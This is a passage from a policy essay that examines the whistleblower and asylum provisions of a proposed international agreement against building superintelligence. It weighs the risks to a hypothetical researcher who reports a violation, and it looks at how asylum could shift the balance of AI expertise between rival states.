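Alex would also have to consider his colleagues' safety. As a last resort, the draft permits members to sabotage or attack AI hardware and facilities when there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. Members must limit harm to civilians where practical. The draft neither authorises nor expressly forbids killing researchers, and a strike on the office could kill the other nine. The agreement should expressly prohibit targeting researchers, so that Alex can speak up without putting their lives at risk.

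Even with every amendment suggested here, Alex would remain in serious danger. Secrecy gives him little protection, and his government can veto any finding against it and could threaten any relatives he leaves behind. His best chance is to get everyone he cares about out of the country first, but his government may be watching for that.

### Is asylum a way of recruiting scientists?

If Alex escaped to the rival power, his government could say that its enemy had used an arms agreement to steal one of its best researchers. This objection is serious because there may be so few such researchers. Scher and colleagues quote an estimate from the head of an Amazon AI laboratory that fewer than 150 people could be trusted with the money and computing power to develop a leading model. If 15 of them moved to the rival power, the side they left would lose about a tenth of the world's total.

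A working ban would make the researchers' skills less useful, because nobody could lawfully build more powerful general AI. But if the agreement collapsed, the side with more experts could restart faster. Asylum could therefore change the balance of power even if no researcher broke the rules after moving. It would also give people who wanted only to live abroad a reason to accuse their laboratories.

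The precedents in the draft would not reassure a suspicious government. One is Operation Paperclip, in which the United States hired German rocket engineers after the Second World War. Scher and colleagues also recognise that financial rewards for whistleblowers "may be seen as paying citizens to defect on their own countries". Their text protects someone who reports to any member state, so China would be agreeing to let its researchers take evidence directly to the US government if it signed.

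The agreement could send relocated researchers to a third country that has no leading AI programme. A researcher's home country would still lose an employee, but its rival would not gain one. It would be hard to find countries that will accept these families and resist pressure to give them up. The International Criminal Court already has trouble finding such countries, and a small country might be even more reluctant to anger China or the United States. The parties would need to secure places, and funding for them, before the first interview.

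They could also limit what researchers do after moving. A researcher might agree not to work for the rival's government or AI companies for five years, and the rival might agree to question them only through the inspectorate. This would deter people who were mainly looking for a better job. It would also take away much of the freedom that made leaving worthwhile. The employment fund would therefore have to pay for those five years and help the researcher find other work, and some of their skills would be out of date by the end.

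Equal terms are necessary but would not produce equal results. Suppose China and the United States each have 1,000 researchers who qualify, and 4 per cent of those in China but only 0.5 per cent of those in the United States want to leave. China would lose 40 people and the United States five. A limit of ten a year for each country would cut China's loss to ten, but 30 people would have to wait, perhaps including some in immediate danger. It would be better to have no limit on urgent cases and to send them all to third countries, where they would not strengthen the rival.

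A host state can also lose fewer researchers by treating them well. Researchers who can answer an inspector's questions and return safely to work have less reason to leave, so a government that keeps its promises would lose mainly those who wanted to emigrate anyway. It might still refuse the asylum clause because it did not trust its rival to keep researchers who left from working in the rival's laboratories. Inspectors could check where those researchers worked, but that would require another list of names and jobs, covering people who had already fled one government.
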